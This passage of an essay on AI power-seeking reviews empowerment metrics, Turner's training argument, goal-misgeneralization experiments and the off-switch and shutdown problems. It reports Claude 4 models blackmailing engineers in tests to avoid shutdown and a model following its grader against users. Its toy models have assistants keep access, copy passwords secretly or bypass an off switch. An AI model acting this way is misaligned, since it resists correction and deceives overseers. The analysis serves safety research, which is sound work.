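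In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose an objective that gives extra weight to people with little power and considers a wide variety of goals people might have. The agent maximises it only "softly", which means it chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. *A Fair Objective* takes the same general approach. It measures a person's power by their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want, and combines this measure fairly across people and over time.

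*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) connects the two ways of measuring power. It measures a person's empowerment in bits over a whole period, during which she can react to what she sees, and compares it with the number of goals she might have. Picking one of eight goals takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so a person with only 2 bits of empowerment can't reliably get whichever of the eight she wants.

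Even a good measure of what people can do may miss harm to how they decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, defines disempowerment by whether people's judgments and actions are authentically their own. Under this definition, a user is disempowered if an assistant subtly pressures her into a political view, even though she has as many options as before. Someone who loses a skill because a machine now does the work is not necessarily disempowered.

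A further problem arises when the person wants fewer options. Suppose the engineer can use the assistant to put the server into any of eight states while it has access and obeys her, but can reach only two states if she permanently removes its access. Before she decides, she has ten possible outcomes (3.32 bits) if the assistant would give up its access when asked, and eight (3 bits) if it would refuse. An assistant that chose its whole plan in advance to maximise her empowerment would therefore comply.

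Once the engineer has asked for the access back, however, complying leaves her with 1 bit of empowerment and refusing leaves her with 3. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe empowerment agents as greedy, meaning that at each moment they move to the accessible state with the most empowerment. An assistant that greedily maximized the engineer's empowerment would refuse to return the access, to preserve her options rather than its own.

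## How training could turn a useful means into a final value

Turner argues that ordinary training could lead an agent to value power for its own sake, even if nobody wrote that preference into its objective. Unlike his theorems, which were about what is optimal for an agent that already has a goal, this argument is about how an agent gets its goals.

### The argument, premise by premise

In outline, Turner argues as follows:

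1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The systems will complete these tasks by gaining power.
5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce actions that gain power.
6. The computations that training reinforces will probably favour gaining power for the system's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

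He concludes that AI systems will probably seek power for themselves when they can. In another version, he claims only "a decent chance" of this.

Few people would dispute that developers want autonomous and reliable systems. It is also plausible that many tasks involve gaining power, if "power" includes a password or an hour on a rented computer. Far fewer tasks involve gaining control over people, so the argument more directly supports the claim that training could make systems value access and computing time for their own sake than the claim that it could make them value control over people.

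Assistants also use up power as they complete tasks. They spend their budgets on what users want, and careful ones close the accounts they opened. If training rewards tasks that end with the assistant handing back its access, it reinforces giving up power as well as gaining it. So the argument depends partly on how many training tasks end that way, which a developer could check.

Many training methods strengthen the actions in attempts that go better than expected and weaken those in attempts that go worse. If an assistant sometimes rents a second computer that makes no difference to its chance of success, these effects on renting cancel out on average. Such training therefore systematically reinforces gaining power only where power helps. An agent will come to want power in other cases only if what it learned generalizes to them, and the last premise depends on this happening.

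### How a value can outlast its reason

Many learning agents estimate how much reward will follow from each state. A simple method updates the estimate *V*(*s*) every time the agent moves from state *s* to the next state *s*′ and collects a reward *r*:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + α × (*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ is the discount rate. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before.

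Suppose that having server access always leads to a finished job worth 1, that α is 0.1, and that we ignore discounting. The estimate for having access starts at 0 and rises to 0.1 after one job, 0.65 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. The estimates for earlier states then rise too, because in the formula, arriving at a state with a high estimate has much the same effect as collecting a reward. So the agent learns to give a high estimate to a state that brings no reward of its own.

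Suppose the access stops being useful. If the agent keeps learning, each fruitless experience cuts the estimate by 10%, so it falls to 0.35 after ten experiences and below 0.1 after 22. If training has ended, the estimate stays at 0.99 because nothing corrects it.

A neural network does not store a separate number for each state, so it has to generalise. If access helped with every training job, "access is good" and "access is good when the job needs it" fit the training equally well. Training can distinguish the two only if it includes jobs where access doesn't help.

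An agent also does not always pursue what its training has marked as valuable. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. The network had a *critic*, which estimated future reward, and an *actor*, which chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the end wall, and the coin had no noticeable effect on them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, leaving the position with the highest estimate. Similarly, an agent whose critic gave a high estimate for having access might not try to keep that access.

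### Keys without chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned the agent a reward, but picking up keys earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, which made half the keys useless.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. Langosco and colleagues describe its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest it learned this goal partly because keys are a more frequent signal than opened chests.

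A spare key is close to being an unused option, since a key's only use is to open a chest. The agent also gave up time to collect the spare keys. But it had never seen a maze with more keys than chests, so we can't tell whether it valued the spare keys for their own sake or wrongly "expected" to need them. In a network this simple, there may be no difference between the two. The experiment also tested only whether the agent would collect keys, not whether it would give them up.

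In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment to measure how much contrary experience would remove the habit. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and they varied the share that had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents still overvalued keys until about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. The habit that agents learned in CoinRun was easier to correct. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels.

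Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that rare counterexamples may not be enough to train the habit away. If the maximum reward in any maze is 1, and the habit reduces reward in a share *q* of the mazes, it lowers the agent's average reward by at most *q*. The habit can therefore survive if training stops once the agent is within *q* of the best possible average. In practice the loss may be much smaller. If collecting spare keys wastes 5% of the reward in 2% of mazes, it lowers the average by only 0.1%.

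The researchers tried to correct this by concentrating training on the mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result. This usually helped, but with keys and chests one version did worse than ordinary training. That version estimated the best possible result from the agent's own attempts, and the agent rarely did well by chance when there were few chests. When the researchers calculated the best result exactly, the same method worked even if only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys.

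### A second round of training

A developer might hope that later training would replace an unwanted value. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far later training replaces an earlier goal in 108 small agents. They trained each agent to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained 96 of the agents again, most of them with a different object as the goal. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

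The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and in about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. After the second round of training, agents continued to favour features of their first goal, even when the second goal did not include them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more strongly and learned to value the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise would have.

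This shows that a learned value can outlast the reward that produced it, at least in small agents. But the mazes in the second round contained only the new goal, so the agents had no reason to drop the old value. Colours and shapes were also part of what the agents had been rewarded for reaching, whereas the keys were only a means. No single experiment here shows an agent learning to value a means and then keeping that value through further training in which it lowered the agent's reward.

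### When people reward the means

Developers often train a system with a reward function estimated from people's choices. A person comparing two short records of an assistant's work may prefer the one that ends with the assistant getting server access, because the job will probably succeed from there. Standard methods treat her choice as a judgment of only what happened in the record, so the estimated reward function rewards access for its own sake.

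Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) proved in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that if people compare single steps in this way, then with enough data the estimated reward of each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. If people compare longer records, the estimate mixes reward and long-run value. The result is like the standing bonus for access described earlier, which can change what is optimal.

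An error in the estimated reward function can do severe damage. Suppose an assistant waits an average of 98 hours for a job, spends an hour getting access for a reward of −1, and then finishes the job in an hour for a reward of 100. Its average reward is (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 an hour. Now suppose the estimated reward function gives 2 for each hour with access, instead of −1. By that estimate, the assistant would average (100 + 2)/100 = 1.02 an hour if it carried on as before, but 2 an hour if it got access and stayed there without finishing the job. It therefore never finishes, and its true average reward is −1 an hour, the worst possible.

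This happens because the assistant can hold access all the time but can finish a job only occasionally. Marklund and colleagues proved the result for a three-state example with this structure and expect similar problems in more complex environments. An assistant that stopped working would be easy to notice, but a smaller mistake in the reward might only lead it to hold on to access between jobs.

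### Does this carry over to language models?

Thorstad thinks these failures depend on the systems being very simple. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he accepts that an agent trained on a single game might develop an intrinsic goal of collecting keys, but considers this much less likely for a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. When he suggested to the language model GPT-4o a strategy of collecting keys and ignoring chests, it rejected the strategy and explained why.

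A model that can explain why an action is mistaken may still take it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. A user asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

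To measure how much a model's behavior follows its grader's preferences over another party's, researchers trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of computer code, while another party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other set swapped the two styles. The researchers then compared how often each copy used each style. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the models increasingly used the style the grader rewarded as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to two parties other than the grader, the differences between the copies stayed near zero.

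In a parallel argument about flattery, Turner says that models come to favour approval because training rewards answers that people approve of. The o3 result fits that pattern, since the model increasingly followed something closely tied to reward, even against the wishes of users and developers. But a grader's approval is different from power. Højmark and colleagues also say that their definition does not distinguish a model that values approval as an end from one that uses it to protect some other goal.

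Narrow training can change a language model's behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists training on harmful advice and on cheating at tasks among the causes. This makes it more plausible that habits learned on particular tasks could spread. However, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question why the changes are coherent and persistent rather than scattered errors.

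Other evidence counts against the last premise of Turner's argument. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that it trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on software tests, using prompts that asked for cheating. The model did not learn to cheat. By analogy, a model that gains access because a user's job calls for it might learn only to gain access when asked. But Anthropic's model learned from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning by trial and error might teach something different.

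In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the company (2026) considered whether rewards in training had encouraged this power-seeking behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations and had not covered tasks where the model uses tools. They think the model fell back in these unfamiliar situations on expectations from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. The models' behaviour in the tests improved during reinforcement learning, whereas Turner's mechanism might have made it worse. This is a developer's account of its own models, and it doesn't exclude subtler effects of reward on other behaviour. But it shows that finding a model that holds on to power is not enough to confirm Turner's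 explanation.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern, the online commenter who defended saving up resources without a stated use, thought that Turner's argument added nothing to instrumental convergence. Gwern also argued that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act. Muscles contract when they receive a signal, without working out what the movement is for, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. So even if part of a network seeks power, the agent as a whole may be using that part as a means.

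According to another reader's paraphrase, Turner replied that he meant the opposite. In this paraphrase, the agent as a whole desires power, and the parts of the network that make it up are machinery rather than little agents with their own desires. Gwern did not understand the reply, and the exchange ended there.

The muscle comparison suggests a test, because a muscle normally relaxes when the signal stops. Gwern's description fits if a part of the network pushes the agent to acquire computing power only when spare capacity is worth having. If that part keeps pushing after the agent knows the capacity is useless, the behaviour no longer serves the agent's other goals.

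Turner draws two predictions from his argument about AI systems built within three years of his writing. He expects it to be easier to steer AI agents towards seeking power than towards other goals. He also expects them to seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that do not seem to be part of a larger plan. Gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true, and that one would expect the same of any flexible, intelligent agent. If Gwern is right, confirming the predictions would not settle the disagreement.

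Some recent evidence has the same problem. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that language-model agents rarely broke rules to gain an advantage in their tasks, but did so more often when the advantage was more useful. It found no direct evidence that the agents planned coherently against users. This finding fits Turner's second prediction, but Gwern would also expect agents to break rules more often when the advantage is more useful.

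The two views lead to different predictions when keeping a resource has little or no use. As in the earlier example, suppose server access is worth 0.1 to an assistant as insurance, and an assistant with Turner's kind of motive values it at an extra 0.3.

| Situation | Wants only insurance | Also values access itself |
|---|---|---|
| It learns for certain that the access is useless, and returning it would gain 0.05 | Returns it | Keeps it |
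| Keeping the access harms the task by 0.2 | Returns it | Keeps it |
| A rule that it values at 0.2 forbids keeping it | Returns it | Keeps it |
| A rule that it values at 0.5 forbids keeping it | Returns it | Returns it |

The top row is the clearest test because keeping the access has no value as insurance there. In the other rows, an assistant might also keep the access because it overestimated the chance of a fault. One reader of Turner's argument suggested that an agent might seek too much power because gaining power had often worked before. If the agent has misjudged the odds, accurate information should correct the error. The bottom row shows that an assistant can obey a firm rule and still have the motive to keep the access.

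We can't settle the matter by asking the agent. Turner imagines one that rents a little more computing power than it needs, and a more dangerous one that copies itself to other machines and says this will help it serve the user. He thinks such an agent might care deeply about people and sincerely believe its own explanation.

### What could prevent it

Ordinary training puts some pressure against useless habits, because they waste time and resources. The experiments with keys and chests show that this pressure can work, but it can be too weak if the waste is rare or small. To strengthen it, a developer could add training tasks in which extra access or computing power makes the result worse, or penalize the agent for whatever it holds but doesn't use. The evidence for adding such tasks comes from small game-playing agents, and those experiments did not test a penalty for unused resources.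 Too large a penalty would also discourage the sensible reserves that Gwern defends.

Penalties might teach a model when to hide a preference instead of removing it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that seeks reward can behave just like a well-intentioned one while being graded, so training against bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A developer can also remove tasks that reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic says in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that it has renewed its efforts to remove such tasks. It also reports an improvement in behaviour and hypothesises, with some supporting evidence, that updated training environments caused it.

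The evidence is better for training models on values and the reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical to achieve its goal. In their tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, this reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement with far less data.

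In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, so useful values can persist as well as harmful ones. But blackmail is much more obviously wrong than keeping a spare password, and a model could learn to refuse to blackmail people without becoming more willing to return the password.

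Turner proposes basing some of the training signal on the network's internal activity, since an agent's actions may not reveal why it gains power. This would require a way to recognise the motive in that activity, and he offers the idea as a direction for research rather than a tested method.

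## Cooperating while keeping the power to do otherwise

An agent could value open options for their own sake and still do good work, since its tasks may go equally well whether or not it later gives back what it no longer uses. The small model below is only an illustration of what would then determine whether the agent gave something back, and its numbers do not come from any real system.

### A spare server

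Suppose the assistant has finished moving the database and has a spare server left over. It will do its assigned work equally well with or without the server. Keeping it costs the assistant 1, in units of utility. There is a 1% chance of an emergency in which having the server would be worth 20. If *v* is the intrinsic value that the assistant places on having the server, then

value of keeping the server = 0.01 × 20 + *v* − 1

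| | Expects an emergency with a 1% chance | Knows there will be no emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic value (*v* = 0) | −0.8, so it hands the server back | −1, so it hands the server back |
| Intrinsic value (*v* = 2) | 1.2, so it keeps the server | 1, so it keeps the server |

The purely instrumental assistant hands the server back because keeping it would mean giving up 1 for protection worth 0.2. It would keep the server only if it thought the chance of an emergency was above 5%. The assistant with *v* = 2 keeps the server in both cases, because nearly all of the server's value to it is unrelated to emergencies.

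The cost of keeping the server has to matter to the assistant. If the only cost is a bill that the company pays, and the assistant doesn't care about the company's money, even the purely instrumental assistant will keep the server for the 0.2 of insurance.

### Four agents that do the same work

Now compare four assistants whose work is equally good:

- The *insurer* wants the server only in case of an emergency.
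- The *defector* is waiting for a chance to misuse the server. It thinks there is a 1% chance of an opportunity that would be worth 300 to it, and it doesn't care about emergencies.
- The *keeper* values having the server at 2, in addition to its insurance value of 0.2.
- The *yielder* values the server exactly as the keeper does, but it also cares a good deal about doing what people ask.

Suppose complying with a request is worth 5 to the one that yields and 0.1 to each of the others. The table shows the most each assistant would give up to keep the server.

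| | Before anyone asks for it | Knows there will be no emergency | Knows that any misuse would fail | After a request to hand it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Defector | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Keeper | 2.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Yielder | 2.2 | 2 | 2.2 | hands it back even if keeping it is free |

Raising the price of keeping the server shows how strong an agent's motive is, but not which motive it has. At a price of 2.5, only the defector still keeps the server, but a keeper with an intrinsic value of 4 would keep it at higher prices than the defector would. Giving the agents information is more useful for identifying the motive. The insurer loses interest in the server when it learns that there will be no emergency, and the defector loses interest when it learns that misuse would fail. Neither fact matters much to the keeper.

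A request to return the server distinguishes the yielder from the keeper, but it may not expose the defector. Suppose the engineer would replace the assistant if it refused, and the defector expects other opportunities worth 10 if it stays. The defector will then return the server at once. The engineer might see the harmless insurer hesitate over a free server while the dangerous defector complies, so a system's willingness to return things is not good evidence that it can be trusted with them.

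Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses his dog to illustrate preferences like the yielder's. On a walk, the dog picks up something disgusting and drops it when Thorstad tells it to. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but given that Thorstad has asked it to drop the thing, it would rather drop it.

Thorstad uses this example to criticise a theorem about agents that can influence whether somebody presses their shutdown button. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that an agent that meets a few conditions that look harmless will often interfere with the button, even if it must give up something it values to do so. It will try to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and try to get it pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen if it shuts down. One of the conditions is that the agent cares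 only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

Thorstad argues that a request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It gives the agent information, since people who ask an agent to stop may have seen a danger that it has missed. It also makes carrying on an act against somebody's wishes. An agent that cares about people's wishes is unlikely to be indifferent to that, so Thornley's condition fails. The information alone could change the insurer's mind, but it would change the keeper's only if the danger outweighed the value the keeper places on the server.

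The disagreement is partly about how easily we could build a yielder. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) agrees that we should try to train agents to be averse to resisting shutdown, but doubts that we can do so reliably, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user isn't. Thorstad replies to this kind of worry that an agent which sometimes does what we don't want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares it to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him. This reply helps less with the spare server, because an agent could care enough about people to avoid a catastrophe but not enough to return a server.

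### From keeping to getting

Whether the keeper would also acquire new servers depends on the form of its preference. Suppose that obtaining a new server takes effort worth 0.5, that keeping each one still costs 1, and that we can ignore the insurance value. Four assistants could all value their present server at 2 and differ about the next ones:

| What the assistant values | Keeps the server it has | Gets a second | Gets a third |
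|---|---|---|---|
| Every server equally, at 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| The first at 2, the second at 1.2, the third at 0.72 | yes | no | no |
| Only the server it already has | yes | no | no |
| Every server at 2, but it would give up 3 to avoid taking one without permission | yes | no, unless it has permission | no, unless it has permission |

Only the assistant in the top row goes on collecting servers by itself. If the value of further options declines fast enough, another server soon stops being worth the effort. Taking the logarithm of the number of options does not guarantee such a decline, because when options combine, each new one can add the same number of bits. An assistant that values only what it already has resembles the players in Shin and Ariely's door game, who seemed to mind losing an option more than they enjoyed having many.

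Another value, such as an objection to taking things without permission, can outweigh the assistant's wish for more servers. But the assistant may not object to keeping the first server, which the company gave it. A rule that only covers acquisition would not change what it does with that server.

Even an assistant that wants no new options for their own sake can have an instrumental reason to acquire one, because it may help protect an option the assistant already values intrinsically. Suppose the assistant values having its server tomorrow as well as today, with tomorrow's access worth 2, and thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will take the server away tonight. It would then give up as much as 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for a safeguard against this, such as a second administrator account. An assistant that cared only about the options it has at this moment would not have this reason to acquire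 the account.

### When taking power would be rational

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out conditions for an AI system to seek power in ways that people did not intend. He calls this "going rogue", and divides the conditions into three groups:

- *Agency*: the system makes plans, acts on them consistently, and considers plans that involve going rogue.
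- *Motivation*: the system cares about the results of its actions, over a period long enough for it to gain power and then use it.
- *Incentives*: the best plan that involves going rogue is better, by the system's own standards, than the best plan that doesn't.

The motivation condition is easier to meet if an agent values options for their own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Breaking into other computers might help in principle, but there may not be time. A system that valued computing power for its own sake would only need enough time to get it, because it would not have to use it.

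Keeping power can also require less agency than Carlsmith has in mind. An assistant usually needs a plan to break into a computer, but it can keep a server without one, just by not handing it back.

For the incentives, Carlsmith compares how satisfied the system would be without going rogue with what it would get by trying. The second part depends on how much it values success (its *ambition*), how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way (its *inhibition*), how much it dislikes failing, and how likely it is to succeed. One simple way to combine these is to say that the system should try if

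*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction

where *p* is its chance of success. Suppose the engineer is about to remove the assistant's access to the spare server, and the assistant could secretly copy the password. Let its satisfaction be 0 if it does nothing, its inhibition about deceiving her 1, and its aversion to getting caught 3. We can leave out the cost of upkeep.

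The insurer's ambition is only 0.2, so it would not copy the password even if it were certain to succeed. The keeper's ambition is 2.2, so it would copy the password if its chance of success exceeded about 71%. If getting caught would also mean losing other options that the keeper values at 6, the threshold rises to about 88%. An agent that values options for their own sake therefore has more to gain from taking power, but also more to lose if the attempt fails.

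An agent that moderately values open options for their own sake might refuse to return a server but still not steal a password, because refusing may involve no deception and little risk. Carlsmith points out that the risk of failure and an agent's inhibitions become weaker safeguards as systems become more capable. A system with many easy routes to near-absolute power would have little reason to fear failure, and could probably find a route that avoided its inhibitions.

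He also thinks writers on AI focus too much on the extremes of perfecting a system's motives and making it safe whatever its motives are. Societies prevent crime partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it hard to get away with. Similarly, the company could try to weaken the keeper's attachment to the server, make copied passwords useless, or do some of both.

### Giving up the power to betray

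So far, only the assistant has had a choice. But people may decide how much to trust an agent based on what it could do to them, and then an option can harm the agent even if the agent never uses it.

Suppose the engineer can let the assistant run a profitable project or keep the project to herself. If she trusts the assistant with it, the assistant can honour her trust or betray it:

| | Engineer gets | Assistant gets |
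|---|---|---|
| She does not trust it | 1 | 1 |
| She trusts it, and it honours her trust | 2 | 2 |
| She trusts it, and it betrays her | 0 | 3 |

Suppose both know the payoffs, and the assistant cares only about its own. If the engineer trusts it, it will betray her, because it gets 3 by betraying her and 2 by cooperating. She can predict this, so she doesn't trust it, and each of them gets 1. If the assistant first gives up the power to betray her, and she can see that it has done so, she will trust it and each will get 2, so the assistant gains 1 by having fewer options.

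The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of reasoning famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would gladly promise not to, but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a crime that the kidnapper could later reveal, or commit one in front of him if there was nothing to confess. Similarly, companies benefit from the "right" to be sued, because without it others would not lend to them or sign contracts with them.

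The engineer has to be able to check that the power is gone. If she wrongly believes that the assistant has deleted its only password, the assistant can betray her and get a payoff of 3. So an agent that wanted only the highest payoff would rather pretend to give up its power, and would really give it up only if she could check.

Now suppose the assistant also values having the power to betray at *v*, whether or not it uses that power. If it keeps the power and the engineer doesn't trust it, it gets 1 + *v*. If it gives the power up, it gets 2. It will therefore keep the power if *v* is more than 1. For example, if *v* is 1.5, the assistant gets 2.5 by keeping the power, but the engineer gets 1 instead of 2. The assistant's preference leaves her worse off even though it has never betrayed anyone.

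The same thing can happen with an assistant that would never betray her. Her expected payoff from trusting it is 2 times the probability she gives to its honouring her trust, so she trusts it only if she puts that probability above 50%. If she puts it at 40%, an honest assistant that values the power at 1.5 will keep the power and go without the project. If she puts it at 60%, she will trust the assistant anyway, and its attachment to the power makes neither of them worse off. So an agent with this motive could work well with people who already trust it but poorly with people who don't.

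The engineer could also pay the assistant to give up the power. With *v* at 1.5, the assistant needs at least 0.5 in compensation, and the engineer can offer up to 1, which is what she gains from being able to trust it. They can make a deal as long as *v* is below 2. Above that, the assistant values the power more than the two of them together value cooperating.

### Whether one agent's power is another's loss

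Keeping power does not always take it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend is therefore sure to get any pizza they ask for, so they all have absolute power over the order at the same time. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to each other, because one person can get her way only if the others can't stop her.

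This can be made more exact for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Let a player's power be the most she could get, given what the others are doing. This is at least as much as she actually gets, so the players' powers add up to at least the total. They add up to exactly the total only if no player could do better by changing what she does, which is a *Nash equilibrium*.

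For example, Ann and Ben each secretly choose heads or tails. Ann wins 1 if they match, and Ben wins 1 if they don't. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 0.5 whatever they do, so their powers add up to 1. If Ann always chooses heads while Ben still chooses at random, Ben could win every time by switching to tails. His power is then 1 and Ann's is still 0.5. Their powers add up to 1.5, more than the 1 there is to win, only because Ben is missing an opportunity. If players with opposed interests miss no opportunities, one player can gain power only if another loses it.

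The engineer and the assistant are not usually in such a game, since both want the database to work. Both can have the power to repair it. But they can't both have the final say over whether the assistant keeps its access. If the engineer can remove that access whatever the assistant does, the assistant can't keep it against her wishes.

It therefore matters whether the assistant values having access or having the final say. If it values access, she can often satisfy both the assistant and herself by leaving the access in place and keeping the right to remove it. But she can satisfy a desire for the final say only by giving up her own control. Similarly, in Basteck and Lojkine's example of choosing offices, Ann could not have the choice for herself without also having power over Ben and Cat.

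### The off switch

Shutting an agent down leaves it with only one option, which is to do nothing. An agent that values options for their own sake might therefore return any single resource and still resist shutdown. For example, the assistant with ten servers values each bit of options at 0.1 and the engineer's request at 0.2. It would return one server and lose 0.1, but it would refuse to shut down because it would lose all ten bits, worth 1 in total. It would mind a short pause much less if it trusted the engineer to restart it with the same servers.

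Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a robot would want a person to be able to switch it off. Their robot wants to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action that is worth *U* to her, and it has three choices:

1. It can act at once, bypassing her off switch. She gets *U*.
2. It can switch itself off. She gets 0.
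3. It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either allows the action, and gets *U*, or switches the robot off, and gets 0.

Suppose she knows what *U* is and always chooses well. If the robot waits, the action goes ahead only when it is good for her. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

This is the formula for option value, with "act" and "stop" as the two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note its connection to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility. The robot keeps the person's option open to guard against its own mistakes.

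For example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2. Waiting has an expected utility of 6, because she will stop the action if it is bad. If the robot were certain that the action was good, waiting and acting at once would have the same expected utility.

The result depends on the person's decision being informative. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off whether the action was good or bad, waiting would never be better than the best alternative. People's decisions are more informative than lightning, but people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, it should wait only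 if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should not let the toddler switch it off.

When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when it gets slightly better, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

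Designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this trade-off gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself.

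The effect of adding intrinsic option value to the robot's motives depends on whether the robot values running or having the final say. The next table assumes that the person always decides correctly and that the robot keeps running unless she stops it.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait | Robot bypasses her if it values the final say at more than | Robot bypasses her if it values running at more than |
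|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

A robot that values having the final say loses it by waiting for a person's decision, whatever she decides. It will wait only if the benefit of her judgment outweighs this loss. When the robot is nearly sure it is right, her judgment adds little, so even a weak attachment to the final say is enough to make it bypass her.

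A robot that values running loses that value by waiting only if the person switches it off, which she does only when its action would cause a harm of 10. If it values running at more than 10, it will bypass her however likely the harm is. Making the robot more uncertain would not make it more willing to wait. The off-switch game assumes that the robot cares only about what is good for the person, and uncertainty about her preferences does not correct for anything else it wants.

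### Not paying to avoid shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can either defer to her or block its own shutdown. Incomplete preferences are also central to Thornley's proposal, which is meant to work even if the machine has the wrong goals.

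Thornley calls a possible "life" of an agent, from startup to shutdown, a *trajectory*. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition he abbreviates as *POST*. For example, an agent might prefer making more paperclips to making fewer when both trajectories last ten steps, or when both last a hundred, but have no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any hundred-step trajectory. In his terms, an agent lacks a preference between two things if it chooses between them at random.

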